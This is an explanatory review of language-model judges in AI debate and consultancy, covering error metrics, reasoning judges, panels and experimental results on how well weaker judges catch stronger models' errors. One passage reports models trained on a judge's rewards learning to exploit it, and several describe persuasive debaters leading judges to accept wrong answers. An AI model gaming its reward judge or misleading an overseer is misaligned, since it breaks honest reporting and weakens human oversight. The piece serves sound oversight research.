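# Single judge models and panels of models as detectors of errors in AI debates

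## What a debate judge does and how its errors are counted

A language model judge is a large language model that reads text written by others, usually other models, and returns a verdict or a score. According to the review *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a judge commonly scores one output against stated criteria, picks the better of two outputs, or works through a checklist. Developers use such judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a judge's verdicts can serve as the reward in training another model.

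In an AI debate, two models argue over an answer, and a judge rules after reading the debate transcript, the written record of their speeches. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this arrangement in 2018 as a way for people or weaker models to supervise stronger models. A judge who could not find a flaw unaided may still recognise it once an opponent has pointed it out. Whether a particular judge model does so has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on what the experimenters ask the judge to do and how they count its mistakes.

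The word "debate" also covers a procedure without a judge, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and finish by agreeing or by taking a majority vote. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) both distinguish debate for oversight from debate for answer generation. A good score in the procedure without a judge means that the group often ended on the right answer. It is weak evidence about error detection, since no model had the job of ruling on another's argument. It is also unclear whether the arguments change the models' answers. When Qian had committees of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions, members ended with the option they had started with in at least 92% of comparisons.

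### A debate and a consultancy, step by step

Elasky and colleagues run what they call a proposer-critic debate, which goes as follows.

1. The proposer reads the problem and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution and commits itself to agreeing or disagreeing with it.
3. Both write an opening speech at the same time, so that neither sees the other's.
4. Both write a rebuttal, having read the openings. Neither may change sides.
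5. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the speeches, and rules the solution correct or incorrect.

The critic is free to agree, which is unusual. In the main experiments of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), two debaters argue for opposite assigned answers and the judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setup and gives each debater three turns of at most 100 words. It also swaps the order of the speeches to offset position bias, in which the speaking order changes the verdict.

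Debate is compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears one model's case and no critic. Kenton and colleagues assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time and let the judge question the consultant. They concede that this design makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Elasky and colleagues use an open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution, so no model has to argue for an answer it would not have given. They also run an openings-only consultancy, in which the judge sees the solution with no argument for it, and an openings-only debate, which adds only the critic's first statement.

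An invented case will serve for the rest of this section. A shop raises the price of an 80-euro coat by 25%, and later cuts the new price by 25%. What does the coat cost now? The proposer writes:

1. A rise of 25% adds 20 euros, so the price becomes 100 euros.
2. The cut is also 25%, so it takes off 20 euros.
3. 100 − 20 = 80.
4. The coat costs 80 euros.

The right answer is 75 euros, because a quarter of 100 is 25. The error is in step 2; step 3 correctly subtracts the result of step 2. The critic objects in one clumsy sentence that the cut applies to the raised price. The proposer explains at length, and very clearly, that equal percentage increases and cuts cancel out. In a consultancy, the judge would see the four steps and the proposer's clear explanation, but not the critic's objection.

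### Four judging tasks

Suppose first that the experimenters give the judge two answers, 75 and 80, and ask which is right. This is the kind of task Kenton and colleagues and Carro and colleagues use. The judge can succeed by doing the sum itself and ignoring the debate, so both teams need a baseline. Kenton and colleagues ask the judge the question without debaters, while Carro and colleagues ask for an answer and a confidence score before and after the debate.

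Elasky and colleagues set a different task, in which the judge must say whether a given answer is wrong. The judge sees only the answer 80, and it may well accept that answer at the end of a neat derivation even if it would have chosen 75 when shown both.

Identifying the faulty step is harder still. A judge might correctly reject the 80 but wrongly blame step 3, claiming that the subtraction should give 75. A faulty argument can also reach a correct answer. Suppose a proposer writes that a 25% rise followed by a 25% cut always lowers a price by 5 euros, and concludes that the coat costs 75. The rule is false (the loss is a sixteenth of the original price, which happens to be 5 euros for this coat), but the answer is correct, so a judge that checks only final answers would find no error. Elasky and colleagues encountered this problem in pilot debates on mathematics. In one, about an inequality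 for concave sequences, the final number was right, but the critic had accepted the argument's central claim without checking it. Partly for this reason, they limited their main experiments to programming and grid puzzles.

A judge can also rate how good an argument is. The proposer's speeches are clearer and more complete than the critic's one clumsy sentence, so a judge that scores them higher on those criteria has made no mistake. Much of the literature in Yu's review measures how closely judges agree with human ratings of quality, but we can learn little from that agreement about how many wrong steps a judge would catch.

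Two studies measure the gap between these tasks, though both use written solutions rather than debate transcripts. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,860 steps in 200 model-written answers to olympiad-level problems. On a scale where guessing scores 50, GPT-5 scored 89.7 at judging whether a whole solution was sound and 70.6 at identifying the first wrong step. gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model, scored 83.9 and 46.1. Some of its gap comes from how the question was asked, because its second score rose to 66.4 when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected.

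Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave eight judge models 237 physics solutions, 107 of which contained a false step. On average, the judges reported an error and named the right step in 26% of the flawed solutions, and reported an error at the wrong step in another 36%. The labels are somewhat uncertain, since the human and AI annotators agreed in only about half the cases where both named a step. But even on the 19 flawed solutions where every source agreed, the judges found the step in only 38%.

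In the same experiment, the judges detected many more errors in physics solutions with wrong final answers when they were shown the correct answer. There was no evidence that detection improved for the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a false step. A rule that only compared final answers would have outscored the average judge on overall detection.

### Reasoning judges, and several judges at once

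A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. "Reasoning-specialised judge" can simply mean a reasoning model used as a judge, as in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which compares reasoning models with ordinary judges as the source of reward for training other models.

The term can also mean a model trained specifically to judge. *JURIST* (2026) describes a small judge that writes out its reasoning and then names the better of two candidate programs. EvalPlanner, one of several systems summarised in *CAMEL* (2026), writes an evaluation plan, carries it out and then gives a verdict. The judge in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns to write code, run it and revise its reasoning based on the output.

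The training in *JURIST* rewards a correct choice between candidates, not the written reasoning itself. This trains a judge for the first of the coat tasks. Whether it also helps the judge find step 2 would have to be tested.

There are also several ways to have more than one model judge a debate. The simplest is a voting panel, in which each judge reads the transcript alone and a rule combines the verdicts. The panel is mixed if the judges are different models and homogeneous if they are copies of one model. One argument for mixing models is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own or its model family's text higher than the quality warrants. But extra votes add little when error correlation is high, meaning that the judges are wrong on the same items.

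Judges can also discuss a debate before they rule. Carro and colleagues test groups of three to seven judges on the same debate, with and without discussion. Yu describes versions with assigned roles, such as CourtEval, where one model grades an output, a second criticizes the grade, a third defends the output, and the first then revises its grade. These exchanges are also called "debate", but here the evaluators are the ones debating.

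A critic that passes its critique to one judge, as in the coat example, is also a multi-model check, though the critic has no vote and the judge may ignore it. *JudgePanel* (2026) is hard to classify as either a single judge or a panel because it trains one compact model to reproduce a panel's deliberation, which avoids running several models.

### Counting the errors

A judge that rules answers correct or incorrect can miss an error by accepting a wrong answer or argument, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct one. For example, if 20 of 100 debate transcripts end in a wrong answer, and a judge catches 14 of those but also rejects 8 of the 80 correct answers, it has missed 6 errors and raised 8 false alarms.

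| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong answers | 14 caught | 6 missed errors |
| 80 right answers | 8 false alarms | 72 rightly accepted |

The judge's accuracy is (14 + 72)/100, or 86%. This is only 6 percentage points above the 80% that a judge would score by accepting everything and detecting no errors.

Looking at the two rows separately solves this problem. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers the judge catches, here 14/20 = 70%. Specificity is the share of right answers it accepts, 72/80 = 90%. Balanced accuracy is their average, 80%, and Youden's J is their sum minus one, 0.60. The judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and its J is zero, the same as guessing would give. In the physics study, one of the eight judges, deepseek-v4flash, had the opposite problem. It caught 97% of the flawed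 solutions by flagging nearly everything, and accepted just 8% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy was 52.5%.

Anyone acting on the alarms also needs to know their precision, the share that are correct. Here it is 14/22, or 64%, so more than a third of the alarms flag correct answers.

Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1. The F1 score for a class is twice the number of correct verdicts in that class, divided by that doubled number plus the errors of both kinds. For the class "incorrect" that is 28/(28 + 8 + 6) = 0.67, and for "correct" it is 144/(144 + 8 + 6) = 0.91. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.79. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.44.

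Macro-F1 and precision both change with the proportion of wrong answers in the test set. If the same judge, which catches 70% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of correct ones, is given 1,000 transcripts of which only 50 have wrong answers, it catches 35 and raises 95 false alarms. Precision falls from 64% to 27% and macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.66, while balanced accuracy stays at 80%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for this reason that balanced accuracy is the better measure for choosing a judge. In one of their cases, with 8.3% of items in the rarer class, a judge that caught 76% of those items scored lower on both accuracy and macro-F1 than one that caught 57%.

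If one model errs 10 percentage points more often than another, a judge with a J of 0.60 will on average measure a difference of 6 points, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

The objection matters less for Elasky and colleagues' comparison of debate with consultancy, because they hold the proposer's answers fixed, so the proportion of wrong answers is the same in both. It still applies to comparisons of their macro-F1 with a figure from another dataset, where that proportion may differ. The problem mostly disappears in tests where the judge picks one of two answers, and plain accuracy is adequate there, with 50% as chance.

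Balanced accuracy weights the two rates equally, but they may not matter equally for training. Elasky and colleagues point out that a missed error rewards a model for flawed work, whereas a false alarm only withholds a reward the model had earned.

The papers define "positive" differently. Elasky and colleagues count endorsing the proposer as positive, so their "false positive" is a missed error. Yeadon and colleagues count the presence of an error as positive, so their false positive is a false alarm. Pandit and colleagues count correct work as positive, so their "true negative rate" is the share of errors caught. Their "Balanced F1" is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and specificity, not macro-F1, and it is zero for a judge that accepts everything.

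Error rates also differ in their denominators. Elasky and colleagues report the judge's false positives as 8.7% of all debates in one set of 976 programming debates. Only about 26% of the proposed solutions were wrong, so the judge missed roughly a third of the wrong ones.

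## Comparisons of judges with and without extended reasoning

Experiments that vary only the judge's reasoning on a fixed task have used pairs of answers, single answers, translations and summaries, but not debate transcripts. Their results apply to one part of a debate judge's work, telling what is right from what is wrong in a finished text. The experiments did not test how a judge handles a critic's objection or a proposer who evades one.

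### The same model with thinking on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each can reason at length before its verdict (thinking mode) or skip that step (non-thinking mode). Both modes use the same weights and prompt, so a stronger base model cannot explain any difference between them. The judges chose the better of two answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in four categories, and saw every pair in both orders.

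The team also tried other ways to improve the non-thinking judges, such as showing them example verdicts or a reference answer from a stronger model. The accuracy and compute use of the 4-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| 4-billion model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1× |
| with seven example verdicts | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2× |
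| with a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4× |
| with a written rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3× |
| three runs combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3× |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8× |

Thinking raised the average over the four categories by 10.5 points. Combining three non-thinking runs cost more and added less than one point, which suggests that extra votes may not replace extra reasoning.

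Nearly all of the gain from thinking came from pairs of answers that require reasoning to compare. On ordinary chat, the thinking and non-thinking modes performed almost equally. On Chat Hard, where the answers differ subtly, only the thinking mode was right on 22.5% of items, only the non-thinking mode was right on 4.0%, and both were wrong on 17.3%. On safety questions, using a rubric worked much better than thinking. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires applying a policy.

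Thinking raised the smallest model's accuracy on reasoning pairs from 51.5% to 70.3%, but even with thinking on, the model scored 46.6% on Chat Hard and 48.1% on safety, below the 50% expected from guessing. In a smaller trial of the 4-billion-parameter model across 23 languages, thinking raised average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%.

The 4-billion model was then tested on how often it kept its verdict when the material was altered. When the answers were swapped, its consistency was 83.4% without thinking and 91.3% with it. With an added sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, it was 86.6% and 91.8%. Consistency was lowest when the worse answer was padded with extra words, at 73.9% without thinking and 83.5% with it. On padded Chat Hard pairs, the thinking judge's consistency was only 71.9%. It was also slightly less consistent than the non-thinking judge on Chat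 Hard when a sentence named the supposed author of an answer (83.7% against 85.7%).

A debate has rough equivalents of all of these: a speaking order, a long-winded speaker, and a speaker who claims that everyone agrees. But the steadier verdicts are probably not a separate benefit from the accuracy, because a judge that has worked out which answer is right has no reason to change its verdict when the order changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that, across eight judges, the share of verdicts that flipped with the order was strongly negatively correlated with accuracy (r = −0.957), though on one dataset only.

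### Tasks where more reasoning did not help

*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reasoning models agree better than non-reasoning models with human ratings of translations and summaries. For translations, the judge lists errors and their severity, and the study compares the resulting score with a human one. The comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is the most informative, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 to reason.

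R1 did worse than V3 on most measures. Its correlation with human scores was 0.36 against 0.49 for English–German translations, 0.44 against 0.51 for Chinese–English, and an average of 0.35 against 0.40 for summaries. R1 was far better at rating whether a summary is consistent with its source (0.57 against 0.33), which is the closest of the four summary criteria to finding errors. OpenAI's o3-mini showed the reverse pattern, so these results don't establish that reasoning helps judges assess facts and hurts their assessment of writing quality. o3-mini scored about 0.24 on consistency, against 0.43 for the non-reasoning GPT-4o-mini, but did better on coherence and fluency.

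More reasoning effort helped o3-mini on translations. Its correlation rose from 0.47 at the low setting to 0.58 at the high setting for English–German, and from 0.49 to 0.57 for Chinese–English. The setting made no difference on summaries.

The team also tested distilled models, smaller models trained on R1's written reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter version roughly matched R1 on summaries but scored below the ordinary Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. The 8-billion-parameter version did badly, averaging 0.17 on summaries and 0.31 on English–German, compared with 0.23 and 0.48 for the plain Llama 3.1 8B. Distillation is therefore probably not a good way to get a cheap reasoning judge.

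Most 2026 models reason to some extent by default, so the question for them is usually how much to reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that high effort changed each judge's accuracy, pooled over nine datasets, by at most half a percentage point. On one of those datasets, the judge Luna fell from 71.5% to 68.4% under high effort. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) covers passing or failing written proofs, a task much closer to error detection. Effort mattered a lot for the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and hardly at all for Gemini. Neither result contradicts Jayarao and colleagues, who compared some reasoning with none.

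### JudgeBench: pairs in which one answer is wrong

Human ratings are a weak standard for judging correctness, because a rater may prefer a fluent wrong answer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore built *JudgeBench*, a test in which one answer in each pair is objectively wrong. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, kept the questions it got right only sometimes, and paired a right response with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both, style is of little help in telling which is right. The 350 pairs comprise 154 on general knowledge, 98 reasoning puzzles, 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding.

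The judge sees each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and contradictory verdicts count as a failure. This makes low scores easy to misread. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 0%, and one that picks at random each time gets 25%. A judge that chooses consistently but for irrelevant reasons gets about 50%.

In the original tests GPT-4o scored 56.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%. The later results for o3-mini are more useful here, because they vary the effort of a single model:

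| o3-mini's effort | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Medium | 62.3% | 86.7% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 76.6% |
| High | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

With extended reasoning, the judge gained 20 points on puzzles and less than 5 on knowledge questions. This is presumably because a model can work out a puzzle if it has enough time, but more time won't help it with facts it never learned.

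By October 2026 much smaller open models had reached similar scores. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares three candidates for a judge. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 84.0% over the four subjects, ahead of the far larger Qwen3-235B at 77.5%. (Averaged the same way, o3-mini at high effort gets 86.2%.) In the same month *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reported 88.3% for a judge trained to write out its verdicts. That figure fell to 83.7% when the developers capped its output at 4,096 tokens, because some responses ended before the verdict, a problem that a judge giving one-word answers does not have.

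Small differences between scores from different papers mean little, since every team uses its own prompt and procedure. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scores 73.1% in Tan and colleagues' table and 68.9% in another group's paper.

### Training a judge to reason about verdicts

Developers first trained judges by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce labelled verdicts. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, found that this helped less in subject areas where more questions called for reasoning, though they had only five areas to compare. They switched to reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes its reasoning and verdict several times for the same item. A program scores each attempt only on its verdict and format, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

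In JudgeLRM, the judge scores each of two answers from 1 to 10. During training, it gets 2 points if it ranks the answers as the label does and loses 1.5 if it does not. It can get up to 1 more point for matching the labelled scores, 0.2 for a gap between its two scores at least as large as the label's, and 1 for correct formatting. GPT-4 labelled the 100,000 training items, so the judge also learns to repeat GPT-4's mistakes.

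On PandaLM, a test set with human labels, the 7-billion-parameter base model had an F1 score of 59.8. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 68.0, and reinforcement learning on the same training set raised it to 75.1. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, scored 72.5, although it agreed with the human labels slightly more often than the model trained with reinforcement learning (78.7% against 78.3%). When Chen and colleagues added a small bonus for longer reasoning, F1 dropped to 71.3, so length alone evidently does not help.

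In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 22,000 pairs of responses in which they knew the better one in advance, so they needed no human labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response reached a wrong result. For 17,000 ordinary user requests, the worse response was a model's answer to a distorted version of the request. The judge earns 1 point for a correct verdict. A variant gives the point only if the verdict is correct with the two responses shown in either order.

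J1 is the best source for separating a gain in reasoning from a gain in the base model, because its authors compare several judges built on the same two Llama models. These are their JudgeBench scores, again counting a verdict only if it is right in both orders:

| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.3% | 48.6% |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 30.5% | 46.0% |
| EvalPlanner | 30.2% | 56.6% |
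| J1 | 42.0% | 60.0% |

Training the judge on verdicts added about 10 points at either size. Training a model to imitate R1's general reasoning added nothing on this test, but it raised the 70B model's score on another test, RM-Bench, from 69.5% to 80.8%. J1 also beat EvalPlanner, which was trained on the same pairs with an older method.

The base model matters at least as much. The 8B judge with J1's training still scored below the 70B model without it, and DeepSeek-R1 itself, with no special training as a judge, scored higher than any of them. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) compared 26 judges on programming tasks and found that small reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B could outperform non-reasoning models of up to 70 billion parameters. Reasoning may not fully explain this result, because the models also differ in other ways, including their base models. All 26 judges were unstable when the researchers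 reordered the responses, renamed variables or added misleading comments.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores each answer separately. The 8B model ranked the right answer higher in 57.7% of the JudgeBench pairs, compared with 42.0% for the version that compares two answers side by side. The gap is largely because the order of the answers no longer matters. Separate scoring is closer to the proposer-critic debate, where the judge rules on one answer. But the training only teaches the judge to score the better answer higher, not how high a score should be for an answer to be accepted.

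More recent work varies the source of the reward or lets the judge look things up. *JURIST*, for example, gets its labels by running the candidate programs against tests. *LRBench and Judge-R1* (2026) describes a judge trained by reinforcement learning to search over several turns, which beat single-turn judges. The same work includes more than 100,000 annotated cases from medicine, law and academic review. Leading judges struggled to identify subtle reasoning errors in these long texts. Debate transcripts can also be long, so this result may be a better guide to debate than results on pairs of short answers.

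There is some evidence that reasoning judges also provide better training rewards. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, models trained on a non-reasoning judge's rewards learned to exploit it. Their scores from that judge kept rising while their scores from a separate "gold-standard" judge began to fall. Models trained with reasoning judges scored very highly with the gold-standard judge. I would not read this as proof that their outputs were good, since a model can also learn to get undeserved high scores from a judge that was not used in its training.

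### Solving the problem and judging the answer

The simplest explanation for these gains is that a reasoning judge solves the problem itself and compares results. In the earlier coat example, it would get 75 euros and reject the answer of 80. If so, the judge should do well on problems it can solve. When it can't solve a problem, it has no useful answer to compare, so it should suspend judgment or guess. It may do worse than guessing if its own mistake matches the wrong answer it is judging.

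Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge pairs of answers to them, and the two scores were close overall. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The gaps were larger in some subjects. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly, and GPT-4o was much better at judging mathematics (75.0%) than at solving it (58.9%).

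Similar scores on solving and judging do not mean that the models judge by solving the questions. If GPT-4o judged every pair correctly when it could solve the question, and otherwise guessed at random in each order, it would be right in both orders on a quarter of the remaining pairs. Its score would be 0.546 + 0.454 × 0.25, or 66%, almost 10 points higher than its actual score. The same calculation also overestimates the other three models' scores. The models therefore either misjudge some pairs whose questions they can solve, or do worse than chance on the rest.

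*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found direct evidence of the first. Across models, better solvers were better judges, and all the judges reached about 95% accuracy when given the correct answer. But models still misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the answer pairs on problems they had solved correctly. Sun and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to solve each problem before judging the answers, with half the reward for its solution and half for its verdict. This reduced the failure rate on solvable problems by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when they rewarded only the verdict.

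In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models judge single answers as correct or incorrect, and compared their performance on problems they could and could not solve. The difference appears large. On MMLU-Pro exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 90.8 on those it could answer correctly and 35.3 on those it could not.

Much of this is an artefact. Questions that the judge can answer tend to be easy, so the answers it has to judge are mostly right, and these judges were inclined to say "correct" anyway. Averaged over the datasets, they accepted between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers than were actually right. Lin and colleagues correct for this with a partial correlation. Let G record whether the judge can answer the question, J whether its verdict is right, and A whether the answer under review is right. The link between G and J with A held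 fixed is

r(G,J | A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)).

With invented values of 0.4 for r(G,J), 0.5 for r(G,A) and 0.6 for r(J,A), controlling for A reduces the correlation between G and J from 0.40 to 0.14. In real data, Lin and colleagues found that solving and judging were only weakly correlated. The correlation rose by 0.35 on average when they gave each judge its own answer as a reference. This forces a judge to use its own solution, but a judge that solved the problem incorrectly then grades against a wrong answer.

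*Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026), a later study, reports a similar result. It compares how well 11 models solve problems in each category with how well they pick the better of two solutions. The correlations on four benchmarks ranged from 0.08 to 0.19. So solving ability helps explain why some models judge better than others, but it poorly predicts whether a given verdict is right.

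Some judges instead err toward rejection when they lack the knowledge to grade an answer. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 graded answers to questions about research on perovskite solar cells, many of which depend on statistics from a particular body of papers. It rejected 2.3% of the correct answers when it had the answer key and 30.7% when it had no key and no way to check the statistics. A debate judge also lacks an answer key, but it has the critic's objection, which it can check for itself or merely repeat.

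## Debates with a checkable answer

When a debate is about a question with a known answer, experimenters can compare the judge's verdict with that answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used reading-comprehension questions about a passage that the debaters could see and the judge could not. The team swapped the order of the arguments to offset position bias. Debate helped weaker judges find the right answer, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped further. But Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in such experiments shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. Some of the gain therefore came from debaters supplying missing evidence rather than from the judge noticing flaws in arguments it could fully inspect.

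The 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate's lead over consultancy was smaller, and debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered alone.

Carro and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models in 2026. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement about little-known technologies, and each judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Four other proprietary judges showed no significant change, although Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about chance. Human judges, who knew much less to begin with, improved from 41.3% to 57.6%.

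The team also wrote a true or a false general belief about the topic into the judges' instructions. A debate should help judges given a false belief, since nearly all of them start by choosing the wrong statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result, with its accuracy rising from 3.5% before the debate to 20.2% after it, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. However, a model may treat such a belief as an order to follow, so these judges are probably harder to persuade than judges that are simply mistaken.

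### When both debaters are wrong

In those debates one of the two statements was always true, but Elasky and Nakasako dropped that guarantee in a study published in February 2026. Their debaters wrote their own solutions, and the judge could rule that both were right or both wrong. The tasks came from BigCodeBench+, which contains Python programming problems graded automatically by running tests, and ARC-AGI, which contains puzzles where the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The weaker GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini's debates, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B's.

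The study tested debates between two proposers and debates between a proposer and a critic, each against a matching consultancy. In half of the conditions, the debaters drafted four versions of each speech and used the one that scored highest. With two sets of tasks and two model families, there were 16 comparisons. Debate gave less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of them, equally accurate verdicts in four and more accurate verdicts in one. Judges that saw only the solutions, without speeches, did as well or better in nearly every condition.

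The worst results came from the programming tasks with two GPT-5-mini proposers. GPT-5-nano endorsed 30% of the wrong solutions when it saw no speeches, 39% after a consultancy and 90% after a debate. When both proposers were wrong, its verdicts were 62% accurate under consultancy and 11% under debate. Consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts it gave without speeches, while debate changed 21%, about three quarters of them for the worse.

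Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge that sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. In a later paper, Elasky and colleagues attribute the judge's missed errors to the benchmark instead. They reviewed all 1,140 tasks in the original BigCodeBench and found a flaw in 646 of them, most often an ambiguous specification. One task asks for a series covering the days from a start date to an end date, inclusive. For 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge endorsed them, but both solutions failed the test, so the judge's reasonable verdict counted as a missed error.

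Bad labels of this kind could explain a good part of the 90%. They can't explain all of the study's results, because the February experiments already used a partly repaired version of the benchmark and the ARC-AGI puzzles have exact solutions. Only eight of the 16 comparisons were on programming, so debate must have lost at least three on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

### One proposer and one critic

In May 2026 Elasky and Nakasako, now with Naman Goyal, reported better results. They used the proposer-critic debate described earlier, in which the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. In each of the five pairings, one model was both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family was the judge.

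| Debater, then judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 61% → 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 49% → 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 70% → 47% |
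| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 42% → 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 38% → 43% |

Elasky and colleagues report that missed errors, as a share of all cases, fell by 7.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-35B, 10.0 for Gemini 3 Flash and 9.2 for Opus 4.5. The last column of the table gives them as a share of wrong answers. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-4B are less exact because the two formats did not cover quite the same answers. False alarms changed little. Even with a critic, Opus 4.5 accepted almost half of the wrong grids.

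On the grid puzzles, Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected a correct answer in 21.0% of all cases and wrongly accepted an incorrect one in 16.0% when it saw only the proposed grid. When it also read the proposer's defence, wrong rejections fell to 2.5% but wrong acceptances rose to 27.7%. The defence helped the judge recognise correct rules but also made wrong rules more convincing. Adding a critic reduced wrong rejections to 0.8% and wrong acceptances to 18.5%, still slightly above the 16.0% without speeches.

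The gains from debate are about the same when measured as balanced accuracy instead of macro-F1, at 14.3 points for Qwen3.5-35B, 14.0 for Gemini 3 Flash and 13.1 for Opus 4.5. The team checked this because macro-F1 penalises a judge that nearly always gives the same verdict, and consultancy pushes judges towards acceptance, so macro-F1 could overstate the gains.

To test whether debate helps the judge only by providing more text or more computation by strong models, the team gave the judge two consultants on the programming problems, each defending its own solution. For Qwen3.5-35B, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 with one consultant to 0.717 with two, a difference that could be due to chance, while debate gave 0.833. For Qwen3-4B, adding the second consultant lowered the score from 0.694 to 0.638. The team did not run this control on the grid puzzles.

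The rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. For Qwen3-4B, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and only 28 from acceptance to rejection, with no gain in macro-F1. Leaving them out is also much cheaper. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, a full debate cost about 6 cents per problem, while a debate with only opening statements cost about 2 cents.

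### The mathematics results, and what changed since February

In June 2026 the team added mathematics after all, despite their earlier worry about right answers with faulty arguments. They used olympiad-level problems and corrected many of the reference answers. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Debater, then judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
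| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

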